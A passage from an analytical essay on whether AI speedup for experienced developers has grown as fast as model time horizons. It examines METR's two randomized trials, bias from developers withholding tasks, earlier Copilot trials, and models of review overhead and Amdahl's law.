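Converting back from logarithms gives a range of 1.05 to 2.00. Pairing the opposite ends of the two original intervals would give a wider range, 0.94 to 2.24, but the true value would be at either end only if both estimates were wrong by their full margins, in opposite directions.

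The returning developers provide the cleanest comparison over time because comparing the same people largely controls for skill, coding habits and knowledge of the project. Becker and colleagues had found that familiarity with the code and the size of the project probably contributed to the original slowdown. Easier projects could explain a rise in uplift among newcomers, but not among returning developers who are still familiar with their code.

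It is also the weakest comparison statistically. Ten developers doing an average number of tasks would have supplied only about 140 of the 800. The baseline of 0.84 also comes from all 16 original developers, including the six who did not return. If AI had slowed the ten by only 10% in the first trial, and the other six by more, the ten's improvement would be a factor of 1.34 rather than 1.45. If AI had slowed the ten by 30%, the factor would be 1.59. The developers chose whether to return, so there is no reason to expect that the ten were typical.

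Even repeating the trial with exactly the same developers would not isolate the effect of better models, because those developers had also spent months getting used to AI. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant who worked on the LessWrong website's code described changes around the time of the first trial. The developer could not remember using agents at all at the start, and found that later models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 needed vastly less guidance. The developer could believe that AI had slowed their work in February 2025, but found it much harder to believe that it still did a few months later. This is another self-report, so it is weak evidence about actual speed, but it does show that better models and a new way of working arrived together.

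If the improvement came mostly from developers getting better at using AI, it should level off once they have learned what there is to learn. Improvement that came mostly from better models would not have that limit. Practice could also raise the multiplier without anyone finishing sooner, if heavy users get slower at working without AI, as Nate Rush had suggested.

In the second trial, measured uplift was 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones, but the ratio between the groups could be anywhere from 0.86 to 1.59, so they may not differ at all. One would have guessed the reverse, since Becker and colleagues thought AI might help most on small greenfield projects, but I wouldn't try to explain a gap this uncertain.

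### How much did the effect differ between developers?

The average speedup could be only a few percent even if AI makes a few developers twice as fast. An independent reanalysis of the trial data METR released looked for such differences. It first pooled all the developers in a regression like METR's and found that AI cut task time by 6%. Averaging METR's two estimates, with more weight on the more precise one, also gives about 6%.

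The reanalysis then split the tasks by how much time the developers had estimated, before the draw, that AI would save. AI cut the time by 12% on tasks where they expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. The difference is probably exaggerated, because the analyst tried several cutoffs and leaned toward one that gave a large gap. The split may also partly separate long tasks from short ones, since developers can only expect to save an hour on a long task.

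Differences between people are harder to estimate from about 14 tasks each. By chance, some developers will get easier tasks with AI and harder ones without it, so AI will seem to help them more than it does. The reanalysis used a mixed-effects model, which estimates a baseline speed and an AI effect for each developer but pulls each AI effect toward the group average. The pull is stronger for developers with less data. In this model, the average time saving was 7% and the largest for any one developer was 25%, a speed multiplier of 1.33.

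So no developer in the sample stands out as working twice as fast with AI. A few might still be that fast, because the model pulls unusually high estimates toward the average whether they reflect a real speedup or luck, and the reanalysis gives no margins of error for individuals. The reanalysis does make it less likely that the average is low because a sizable group of participants gained hugely while others lost just as much.

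The analyst also roughly estimated the effect of the people and tasks that never entered the trial. If half were missing, and that half resembled the most favorable cases in the data, the overall time saving would rise to about 20%, or a multiplier of 1.25. The analyst chose assumptions that favored a large speedup and stressed that no such calculation can correct for data nobody collected. The figure would be much higher only if AI helped far more on the missing tasks than on anything in the sample, and some developers say they have such tasks.

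### Why earlier trials do not extend the trend

The trend rests on only two measurements. Several trials from 2022 to 2024 also assigned AI at random, but that alone doesn't make them comparable enough to plot on the same chart.

The best-known experiment is a laboratory task with GitHub Copilot, which then worked mainly by suggesting code as the programmer typed. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelancers through Upwork in May and June 2022 to write a toy web server in JavaScript. They paid $160 for finishing within half an hour and as little as $20 for taking over two and a half hours. Among the 35 in each group who finished, those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without took 161, a 56% cut in time and a speed multiplier of 2.26. The confidence interval for that cut was wide, from 21% to 89%. The participants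 guessed that Copilot had made them 35% more productive, so they underestimated its help, whereas developers in METR's first trial overestimated the help they got from AI.

Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer then ran field experiments on developers' normal work in 2022 and 2023. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined the three experiments, which covered 4,867 developers. Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week (standard error 10 points, 95% interval roughly 6% to 46%). They also made 14% more code commits, but that difference could be due to chance.

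This 26% differs from METR's figures in more than its unit. Many developers who were free to use Copilot ignored it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those offered it signed up in the first two weeks, and reminder emails five months later brought the share to 42.5%. Cui and colleagues therefore scaled up the difference between the groups to estimate the effect on people who took up the offer. METR estimates the effect of permission, whether or not the developer then uses AI. The two would come out differently even with the same people, tools and tasks. (The Microsoft experiment also ended early, because developers in the control group had heard about AI coding tools and wanted them.)

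In the summer of 2024, Google tested its own AI tools in a trial with 96 of its engineers. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports that engineers with three AI features switched on finished about 21% faster than those without them, with a large margin of error. All of them had the same task, which was to add a logging service to code they had not seen before. The task involved ten files and 474 lines of code, and the researchers expected it to take between half an hour and two and a half hours. They warned that the figure might not hold for other tools or later years.

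| Trial | Participants | Work | Outcome | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | Freelancers | Toy web server | Time to pass the tests | −56% |
| Cui and colleagues, 2022–23 | Company developers | Their normal jobs | Pull requests per week | +26% |
| Paradis and colleagues, 2024 | Google engineers | Set task in unfamiliar code | Time on task | About −21% |
| METR, early 2025 | Maintainers of large projects | Their own tasks | Time on task | +19% |
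| METR, late 2025 | 10 returning and 47 new developers | Their own tasks | Time on task | −18% and −4% |

The 2022 trial has by far the largest speedup in the table, although Copilot then ran on Codex, an early OpenAI model (not the later coding agent of the same name). GPT-4, which came out the following year, had a time horizon of about four minutes. The first METR trial used models with a horizon of about an hour and found a slowdown. If the table showed a single trend, it would mean that AI became less useful for three years while the models improved enormously, and then became slightly more useful again.

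The setting evidently matters more than several generations of models. A freelancer who starts a small standard program from almost nothing, with a bonus for speed, has much more to gain from autocomplete than a maintainer who knows a million lines of code. The outcome measure matters too. Becker and colleagues distrusted counts of pull requests because AI can inflate them. Cui and colleagues reply in effect that a company's habits keep the size of a pull request fairly stable. That may well have been true of autocomplete in 2023, but it would be a riskier assumption for agents that can write an entire pull request.

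Statistical adjustment can't remove these differences, because almost every feature of the experiments varies between the trials in the table. Researchers would have to repeat the same experiment with newer AI to separate its effect from that of a different setting, and only METR's trial comes close to doing this.

### Has uplift grown as fast as horizons?

The returning developers' speed multiplier rose from 0.84, taking all 16 original developers as the baseline, to 1.22. Expressed in doublings, that is

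log₂(1.22 ÷ 0.84) = log₂ 1.45 ≈ 0.54

or about half a doubling. The interval of 1.05 to 2.00 translates to between 0.07 and 1.0 doublings.

The matching figure for horizons depends on which models the developers used, which changed as new ones came out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a fair starting point. Claude Opus 4.1, released just as the second trial began, had twice its horizon on METR's original suite (1.0 doublings). GPT-5's horizon was 2.5 times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on that suite (1.3 doublings) and 3.6 times as long on the newer one (1.8 doublings). Claude Opus 4.5's was 5.3 times as long (2.4 doublings), but METR only added that model to its chart in December 2025, too late for developers to have used it for much of the trial.

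Estimating from the time between the trials gives a similar result. Developers did most of the first trial's tasks in February and March 2025, and the middle of the second trial was probably around November, about eight months later. In eight months, horizons would have doubled 1.2 times on METR's original trend and 1.8 times at the faster rate it measured for models since 2023.

On the central estimates, then, uplift grew by roughly a third to a half of a doubling for each doubling of the horizon. The range around that is very wide:

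| Horizon growth between the trials | Multiplier needed for uplift to keep pace | Growth in uplift per horizon doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 doubling (Claude Opus 4.1) | 1.7 | 0.54 (0.07 to 1.0) |
| 1.8 doublings (GPT-5) | 3.0 | 0.29 (0.04 to 0.55) |

The intervals in the table carry through the uncertainty in uplift but treat the horizon growth as exact, which it isn't.

The upper limit for growth in uplift over the eight months is one doubling, so AI did not become three or four times as helpful on the tasks in the trial. If horizons also doubled only once, the data can't clearly exclude equal growth, but equal growth is well outside the interval if horizons grew as much as the GPT-5 row implies.

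The lower limit is 1.05, and 1 would mean no growth, so the data nominally rule out zero growth. I would not rely on that, because the margin is thin and the calculation treats the 16 original developers as a fair baseline for the ten. The range would include zero growth if the two groups were modestly mismatched, or if the intervals were slightly wider to allow for how much developers vary.

The estimate corresponds to uplift doubling about every 15 months, with an interval from eight months to about nine years. A range that wide is almost no help in forecasting when AI will double the speed of experienced developers.

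A larger second trial would not have fixed this. Even if METR had measured the returning developers' speedup perfectly, the first trial's margin of error would still leave their improvement somewhere between 1.24 and 1.69. Those 246 tasks from early 2025 limit the precision of every later comparison, and nobody can go back to collect more with developers who have never worked with a modern agent. The second trial is also becoming out of date. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the model capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

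All of these intervals cover only chance variation, not the bias from developers who stayed away or tasks they withheld, which METR expects made the measured speedup smaller. For uplift to have kept pace with the longer horizon in the GPT-5 row, the returning developers' true multiplier would have to be about 3, meaning that AI cut their task time by two-thirds. The trial measured a cut of less than a fifth.

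## What happens to the estimate when developers will not work without AI?

If developers avoid working without AI, a trial will probably underestimate how much AI speeds them up, and the error will grow as the tools improve. A trial can only measure tasks that someone is willing to do without AI. Once AI becomes very fast at some kind of task, developers have good reason to keep that task out of the trial, so the data leave out the largest gains. METR's second trial had this problem and several smaller ones, some of which could raise the estimate instead of lowering it.

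### Which way each problem pushes the estimate

Becker, Rush and colleagues (*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026) distrusted the second trial's data mainly because more developers than before declined to take part, not wanting to do half their work without AI. They presumably expected more from AI than the developers who joined. If they were right, the trial underestimates average uplift across open-source developers, but their absence does not distort the estimate for those who did take part.

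Withheld tasks distort the estimate. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, explaining: "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed." AI makes such a task 10 times faster, so leaving it out lowers the estimate. The 30% to 50% is a share of developers, and the share of tasks withheld may be smaller. For example, if 40% of developers each held back a fifth of their tasks, only 8% of all tasks would be missing.

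Tasks that developers withhold before the random draw are missing from both arms, so the comparison between the remaining tasks is still fair. Tasks abandoned after the draw are a bigger problem, because some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI. Suppose half of all tasks take 5 hours by hand and half take 15, nobody can tell which in advance, and AI halves the time for both. If developers give up on the 15-hour tasks whenever they have no AI, the finished no-AI tasks average 5 hours. The AI-allowed tasks take 2.5 or 7.5 hours, so they also average 5. The trial would find no speedup, although the true multiplier is 2.

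The bias can also go the other way. One developer in METR's trial finished none of their no-AI tasks, so the trial has their times only for work with AI. Including those tasks makes AI look more helpful than it is if the developer tends to finish faster than forecast with or without AI, and less helpful than it is if they tend to overrun.

Lower pay probably made refusals and withholding more common, and so lowered the estimate further. For the task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without, a developer assigned to work without AI would earn $900 for the 18 extra hours, compared with $2,700 at the first trial's rate. An experienced developer may turn that down because other work pays better. Based on its interviews and surveys, METR still thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause. The lower rate may also have attracted a different kind of developer, which could have moved the estimate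 in either direction.

Running several agents at once makes it hard to say how long a task took. Developers told METR that they often worked on something unrelated while an agent was busy. A developer might start two agents at nine o'clock, finish both tasks by noon, and log three hours for each. If each task would also have taken three hours by hand, the logs would show no speedup, although the developer did six hours of work in three. Developers who log only the minutes they spend writing prompts, and forget the time they lose switching between tasks, would overstate the speedup.

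Differences in quality could also bias the estimate in either direction. Some developers said that their finished work differed between the two conditions, for instance in code quality or the amount of documentation and tests. The time saved understates AI's benefit if developers used it to write tests they would otherwise have skipped, but overstates the benefit if they accepted worse code. The strict reviews that limited such differences in the first trial may have been rarer in the second trial's smaller projects.

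METR considers unfinished tasks, time logging and quality less serious than refusals and withholding.

### Why the bias grows as tools improve

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. In the first year, AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 60% on the other two. A year later, it saves 10% on five and 80% on the other five.

| | Year one | Year two |
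|---|---|---|
| Time without AI | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| Time with AI | 80 hours | 55 hours |
| True speed multiplier | 1.25 | 1.82 |
| Measured, if the developer withholds half of the high-saving tasks | 1.18 | 1.50 |
| Measured, if the developer withholds all of them | 1.11 | 1.11 |

If the developer withholds every high-saving task from the trial, only tasks with a 10% saving remain, and the measured multiplier is 1 ÷ 0.9, or 1.11, in both years. The trial therefore shows no growth, even though uplift has grown by 45%. If the developer withholds half of the high-saving tasks, the trial shows growth of 27%.

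The size of the error depends on how much work is missing and how much more AI helps with it:

true multiplier ÷ measured multiplier = 1 ÷ (1 − w × (b − a) ÷ (1 − a))

The share of the work that developers withhold, counted in hours without AI, is w. AI saves a fraction b of the time on the withheld work and a fraction a on the rest. In the example, the true multiplier is 1.13 times the measured one in year one and 1.64 times in year two. Better tools increase b because AI saves more time on the tasks it suits, and they increase w because there are more tasks that developers would hate to do by hand. Since w and b are multiplied together, the error can grow faster than either.

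METR's regression would probably be even more sensitive to the omission of high-saving tasks, because it averages proportional changes across tasks instead of adding up hours. It would give multipliers of about 1.31 and 2.36 with all ten tasks, but 1.11 both times without the high-saving ones.

Withholding tasks can also cap the measured uplift. Suppose developers withhold any task that would take more than twice as long without AI as with it. Every task left in the trial then has a multiplier of 2 or less, so the average cannot exceed 2, however good AI becomes. Joel Becker counted the lack of a maximum score as an advantage of uplift trials over benchmarks, but trials lose that advantage if developers withhold the tasks where AI helps most.

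### Is METR's estimate a lower bound?

METR thinks its estimate is likely a lower bound on AI's true effect on these developers. If the developers withhold the tasks where they expect AI to help most, AI should help more across all their tasks than on the ones they submitted.

A skeptic could object that refusing to work without AI shows what developers like or believe, which may have little to do with how much time AI saves. METR notes in its report on a later survey of technical workers that developers in the early 2025 trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. They could therefore have withheld tasks from that trial even though AI was slowing them down. Working with AI can also be less tiring, which is reason enough to dislike working without it. Bowley reads the refusals as a sign that developers now rely on AI, but people can rely on a tool that does not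 make them faster. One participant in the second trial compared working by hand to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The comparison fits either explanation, since a car is both faster and less tiring than walking.

Withholding tasks biases the estimate downward if developers are roughly right about which tasks AI helps with most, even if they are wrong about how much time it saves. Suppose a developer expects AI to save 80% of the time on one task and 20% on another, but it actually saves 15% and 5%. Withholding the first task still makes the estimate too low, although only slightly.

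There is some evidence that developers correctly rank tasks by how much time AI saves. In the first trial, developers said that AI helped more with unfamiliar work, and Becker and colleagues found moderate evidence that it slowed them down less there. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the second trial's data, found a 12% time saving on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour and 5% on the others. This evidence is weak because the first finding relies partly on individual developers' remarks and TFD gave no margin of error for the difference. Developers also forecast well how long tasks would take, but this adds little support, because knowing which tasks are long is different from knowing where AI saves time.

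So the objection is a good reason to doubt that the bias is large, though it does not show that the bias runs the other way. Even the submitted tasks on which developers expected to save an hour or more had a speed multiplier of only about 1.14. If the withheld tasks were similar, adding them would hardly change the result, but they may differ, because developers submitted only tasks they were prepared to do by hand. The task that a developer guessed would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without has an expected multiplier of 10. In early 2025, developers overestimated the multiplier by a factor of about 1.5, and an error of that size would still leave this task with a multiplier of almost 7, far above 1.14.

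The next table shows roughly how much work would have to be missing for the true multiplier to be high. It assumes that AI saves 90% of the time on all the missing work, and that savings on the rest match METR's estimates of 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones.

| True multiplier | Share of work missing, returning developers | Share of work missing, new developers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 21% | 34% |
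| 2 | 44% | 53% |
| 3 | 68% | 73% |

The returning developers would have needed a multiplier of about 3 to keep pace with the growth in time horizons from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5. For the true multiplier to be that high, they would have had to withhold two-thirds of their work, and AI would have to make all of that withheld work ten times faster. This is unlikely because METR thinks the selection affects only a minority of developers and tasks, and a true multiplier of 1.5 is much more plausible.

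These shares are of hours, though, and a few long tasks can account for many hours. Take a developer who submits ten two-hour tasks, on each of which AI saves 10%, and withholds the one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. Only one task in eleven is missing, but it makes up half of the work. The trial measures 1.11, and the true multiplier in total hours is 2. (METR's regression gives each task equal weight, so adding the missing task would raise its estimate only to about 1.36.)

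It also matters whether the developer would ever have spent 20 hours on that task. In a note on how people change their tasks in response to AI, METR (2026) separates time saved from value uplift, which is how much more valuable a person's total output becomes when they can choose tasks with AI in mind. In one example, an engineer writes documents, which take an hour each, and pull requests, which take five hours by hand and one hour with AI. The engineer does more pull requests once they take less time. The speed multiplier is 1.67 for the old mix of tasks and 3.0 for the new one. Value uplift is 2.24, given METR's assumptions about what the engineer finds useful.

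A trial would overestimate value uplift if this engineer submitted everything they now do, and would find no uplift if they withheld all the pull requests. Because the error can go in either direction, a lower bound on time saved is not necessarily a lower bound on value. METR's ordering of the three figures also assumes that people know where AI helps them. METR warns in the note that people choose their tasks by perceived uplift, and that this and other practical problems could reverse the order.

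Nate Rush suggested that heavy users of AI may get slower at working without it, and the essay *cyborg evals* argues that this now applies to most software engineers. It gives the example, without supporting data, of a task that took 8 hours without AI in 2024 and would take 20 now. A developer who finished that task in 8 hours with AI would have a multiplier of 2.5 while being no faster than in 2024. That multiplier correctly measures uplift, which compares developers' current speed with and without AI, but it would overstate how much AI has sped up research since before people used it.

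Chance is another reason to be careful with the term "lower bound". The confidence intervals for both groups of developers include a slowdown, and correcting for selection would not make them narrower. Results can also vary between settings for reasons unrelated to selection. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* reanalyzed the first trial, assuming that effects vary as much as they do in medical and economic trials. Under that assumption, repeated trials could find changes in task time from −55% to +193%, even with no further progress in AI.

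METR's estimate is probably too low for the work these developers now do, but the evidence does not establish by how much. TFD roughly adjusts the estimate to a multiplier of 1.25, but this relies on using the tasks in the sample to guess what the missing ones were like.

### Can a better trial keep the no-AI condition?

METR listed several changes that might reduce these biases. Four of them would still compare AI-assisted work with unaided work, and all four become harder to carry out as AI improves.

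Higher pay should bring back some of the developers who refused and some of the tasks they withheld. The median respondent to a METR survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, which suggests that the typical developer would not demand an extreme amount to work without it. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because Claude estimated the respondents' salaries and partly because the answers varied so much. Some respondents would have given up more than their entire estimated wage. They are probably among the heaviest users of AI, so a moderate raise might fill the trial but still miss the developers METR most wants to measure. Higher hourly pay also gives participants more reason to work slowly, which would bias the result if they did so more in one condition. It would not fix the logs of people who run several agents.

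The trial becomes more expensive as AI gets faster, partly because METR has to pay for all the hours of unaided work, and these make up more of the total. With equal numbers of ten-hour tasks in each arm, the no-AI condition accounts for two-thirds of the paid hours at a multiplier of 2 and 91% at a multiplier of 10. METR may also have to raise the hourly rate, because developers who care about their project would want compensation for the work they gave up. In the ten hours that one task takes by hand, a developer with AI could finish two such tasks at a multiplier of 2 and ten at a multiplier of 10. METR noted in its survey report that trials like this could become increasingly expensive because of the extra effort that unaided work requires.

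**Short, intensive sessions** might attract developers who would give up AI for a few days but not for half of several months' work. Researchers could also watch more closely, which should reduce the number of abandoned tasks and make it easier to record time when several agents are running. But short sessions leave out long tasks, on which agents may save the most time. At a multiplier of 10, a task that fills an eight-hour session without AI takes 48 minutes with it. As AI improves, a session of fixed length would cover smaller and smaller pieces of a developer's normal work, unless METR paid for longer sessions. People who rarely work by hand might also be slowest in their first few days without AI, which would make the measured uplift larger than in a longer trial.

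**Assigning whole developers** means that each participant uses AI for all of their tasks or none. Developers with AI would then have no reason to withhold the tasks that suit it. Developers without AI might still choose different tasks. To prevent that, researchers would have to fix the task list before assigning anyone, but developers could then withhold tasks in case they ended up without AI. More developers would almost certainly refuse to take part, because they would risk losing AI for every task. Some of those assigned to work without AI would probably quit, and if they were the ones who benefit most from it, the two groups would no longer be comparable. Microsoft's experiment with GitHub Copilot assigned access by developer and ended early because people in the control group wanted AI coding tools.

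This design also needs many more people. When each developer works in both conditions, differences in skill largely cancel out. When whole developers are assigned, the trial needs more of them by a factor of roughly

1 + n × (variance between developers ÷ variance between one developer's tasks)

where n is the number of tasks per person. If a fifth of the variation in task times came from differences between developers, the ratio in brackets would be 0.25. With 14 tasks each, METR would need about 4.5 times as many developers for the same precision, or roughly 260 instead of 57. (The calculation ignores differences in how much AI helps each person, and adjusting for developers' own forecasts would reduce the number.) Half of those 260 would have to spend the whole trial without AI, which makes this probably the most expensive of the four remedies when unaided work is slow.

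**Fixed tasks** are the most direct way to prevent withholding, because researchers choose the work and participants cannot keep the best tasks out of the study. Researchers can also check quality against the same standard, since everyone does the same work. People can still refuse to join or give up halfway. The main drawback is less realism, because participants would usually be working on code they don't know. The estimate could also depend largely on the list of tasks. The METR engineer who writes documents and pull requests has a multiplier of 1.67 with a list from before AI and 3.0 with a list of what they do now.

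*we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes using old records of how long tasks took people without AI, so that nobody has to do new unaided work. It estimates that 50 tasks averaging an hour each with AI would cost about $10,000 for every new model, or perhaps ten times that with experts in a field such as AI research. Each task would need engineers who had not seen it before. METR's time-horizon tasks are the obvious source of old timings, but according to the paper they are becoming out of date and AI can already do many of them alone. When AI can do a task alone, measuring how long a person takes with its help reveals little about uplift. Timing new tasks without AI would be far more expensive. If AI made people ten times faster, the same 50 tasks would need 500 hours of unaided work, or about $100,000 at the same hourly rate, for a single attempt at each.

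Researchers could limit that cost by giving everyone eight hours and comparing how far they got. But if nobody without AI reached the point that people with AI reached in the first hour, the trial would show only that the multiplier was above 8. Recruiting developers who have never relied on AI would not solve the problem for long either. *cyborg evals* points out that such developers are already hard to find and no longer represent the average productive developer. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had AI, and only the model differed.

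## Should uplift double when the task horizon doubles?

Researchers can't convert a time horizon into a speed multiplier at a fixed rate, because the time AI saves also depends on how long people spend instructing and checking it, and on how much of their job it can do. They therefore still need a no-AI condition, even though it is becoming hard to run. Uplift should grow more slowly than the horizon while people have to check most of the AI's work, but it could rise quickly once they can safely stop.

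### When AI saves time on one task

Take a task that a developer can do in T hours without AI. With AI, the developer spends c hours writing instructions and reviewing the result. The AI succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the developer throws the result away and does the task by hand, so

expected time with AI = c + (1 − p) × T

The expected time with AI is less than T only if p is greater than c/T, meaning the AI's success rate must exceed the ratio of instruction and review time to unaided time. The speed multiplier is T ÷ (c + (1 − p) × T). It cannot exceed T/c even if the AI never fails, because the developer still spends c hours on every task.

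If a task takes two hours by hand, and instructing the AI and reviewing its work takes 0.8 hours, the break-even success rate is 40%. At a 30% success rate, the expected time is 2.2 hours, which is 10% longer than working by hand. At 70%, the expected time is 1.4 hours, a 30% cut and a multiplier of 1.43. The multiplier would reach its maximum of 2.5 if the AI always succeeded.

A longer horizon helps by raising p. The next table uses METR's logistic curve, with its steepness set so that the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon. The task is still two hours long, with 0.8 hours of overhead.

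| Time horizon | Success rate on a two-hour task | Speed multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 36% | 0.96 |
| 2 hours | 50% | 1.11 |
| 4 hours | 64% | 1.32 |
| 8 hours | 77% | 1.58 |
| 16 hours | 86% | 1.84 |
| 32 hours | 92% | 2.06 |
| 64 hours | 95% | 2.23 |

Six doublings of the horizon produce about 1.2 doublings of uplift. The best of them raises the multiplier by 19%. The last raises it by only 8%, because an AI that already succeeds 92% of the time has few failures left to remove. A developer who knew the AI was below break-even would not use it, so the multiplier in the top row would be 1. The developers in the early-2025 trial were too optimistic about AI to make that choice reliably.

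A given horizon saves less time for developers who know the code well, because METR measures task length by how long newcomers take. A maintainer might need only 0.5 hours for a task that takes a new hire 2 hours. If instructing the AI and reviewing its work still took 0.8 hours, the maintainer would lose time even if the AI never failed.

OpenAI applied this kind of calculation to real work in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on tasks from 44 occupations that take an expert seven hours on average. In one scenario, an expert asks the model for a draft, reviews it, and does the task by hand if the draft is not good enough. Lijo (2026) gives the figures for GPT-5 in *Counting the Bandages*. The expert needs 404 minutes alone, the model takes about 4.5 minutes to produce a draft, and review takes 109 minutes, so the draft must be good enough 28% of the time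 to break even. Graders preferred GPT-5's draft to the expert's own work 39% of the time, which gives a multiplier of 1.12. OpenAI had announced that models could do these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure counts only the model's time.

If the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, the multiplier rises to 1.39, assuming every draft has the same 39% chance of success. That assumption is probably optimistic, since METR found that GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of its longer tasks, and retrying would not help with tasks like those.

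Lijo mainly objects to the assumption that the expert has to redo every rejected draft from scratch. If rejected drafts took no time to fix, the multiplier would be 3.56, so the true value for this way of working is between 1.12 and 3.56. Review alone takes 27% of the expert's unaided time, so even instant and perfect drafts could not raise the multiplier above about 3.7 unless review also got faster.

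### Passing the tests is not enough

In the formula, p should be the chance that the developer can use the result, but coding benchmarks usually measure whether the result passes automated tests. METR (2026) compared the two on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the issues and said which they would merge. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the reviewers which patches came from AI.

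Maintainers disagree with each other about which patches to accept, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, and METR scaled the models' results up accordingly. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The merge rate averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark score (standard error 2.7).

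Some rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the code or did not fix the problem. METR also tried a looser standard, which counted any test-passing patch that the maintainer judged more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The models' scores were still about half their scores from the automated grader, so maintainers' objections to minor details don't explain the gap.

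In the two-hour example, an AI that passes the tests 60% of the time appears to cut task time by 20%. If maintainers reject half of those patches, p is really 30%, and the AI makes the task 10% longer. This again assumes that the developer throws away every rejected patch and spends two hours redoing the task. If fixing the patch took half an hour instead, the expected time at p = 30% would be 1.15 hours and the multiplier 1.74. The time it takes to repair a failure can therefore matter as much as how often the AI fails.

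METR gave the models one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. METR does not claim that the models could not write acceptable patches, and it thinks better prompting would probably fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automated checks. Models have improved a lot since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The study gives much better evidence about the level of AI ability than about its growth. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes on these issues according to the automated grader, and about 8 minutes according to the maintainers. If that ratio stayed constant, both horizons would double equally often. Merge rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference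 shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. This is weak evidence that usable work lags further behind the benchmark each year.

### From one task to a whole job

Developers also spend time on work that the AI does not speed up. Amdahl's law, which originally described computers that split a job between several processors, gives the effect on the whole job:

speed multiplier for the job = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

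Here f is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and s is the speed multiplier on that share.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | s = 2.5 | s = 10 | No limit on s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.22 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.43 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 2.17 | 5.26 | 10 |

The top row may be close to ordinary software development. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing code at roughly 25% to 35% of the development cycle, with the rest including code review, debugging, meetings and working out what the software should do. If AI speeds up 30% of the work, making that part ten times faster instead of 2.5 times speeds up the whole job by only another 12%. AI also helps with some of the other work, so the share it speeds up is probably larger than the coding share.

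Reports from companies fit this pattern. *Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems* (2026), written from inside a large organization, says that even a tenfold improvement in coding productivity leads to only modest gains across the whole process. In data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised code commits by 180% but software releases by only 30%.

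Code review is a bottleneck. At Google, according to *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a developer spends about an hour of active work getting a change through review. If writing the change took two hours, an AI that wrote it instantly could make the developer at most three times as fast. A practitioner interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) said that reviewing an AI's implementation by hand typically took three to four times as long as generating it. Reviewers also miss errors, and *Queue & AI* (2026) models how these come back as rework, which adds to the load on the people who were already the bottleneck.

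Splitting a job between a person and an AI can also create new work. Becker gives the example of two linked tasks, only one of which the AI can do. If the second task requires knowing how the first was done, a developer who gives the first to the AI has to work that out afterwards. Doing both by hand may be quicker, even though the AI is faster at the first task.

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. This is reasonable if coding is useless without the other work. In an analysis of code output at Anthropic, Kwa (2026) notes that if non-coding work takes half of researchers' time and is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can at most double their output. If extra code can replace some of the other work, the limit is higher.

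### What would loosen the limits

Running several agents at once removes waiting time. The one-task formula leaves waiting out, which is fair only if the developer has something else to do. If the developer sat idle for 0.4 hours while the agent worked, the multiplier at p = 70% would fall from 1.43 to 1.11. Parallel agents recover that loss, but they don't raise the ceiling of 2.5, because ten two-hour tasks still need eight hours of instructing and reviewing, plus some time for switching between them.

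Cutting the overhead per task raises the ceiling. If better tests or clearer summaries of the AI's work halved the overhead to 0.4 hours, the ceiling would be 5 and the break-even success rate 20%. At p = 70%, the multiplier would rise from 1.43 to 2. The horizon would have to grow almost fivefold to produce the same gain on its own.

Developers can also save time by checking less than they should. Lijo gives an example in which finding an error takes five minutes on average and a missed error leads to ten hours of lost time. A worker who believes that the AI makes a tenth as many errors as it does saves about 12 minutes per task, but is 33.5 minutes worse off once the extra missed errors are counted. A trial that stops timing when the developer hands over the work would record the 12 minutes as uplift.

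Amdahl's law leaves out tasks that nobody would have done without AI, because they take up none of the original working time. To include them, we have to estimate how much the work is worth.

### Speed uplift and value uplift

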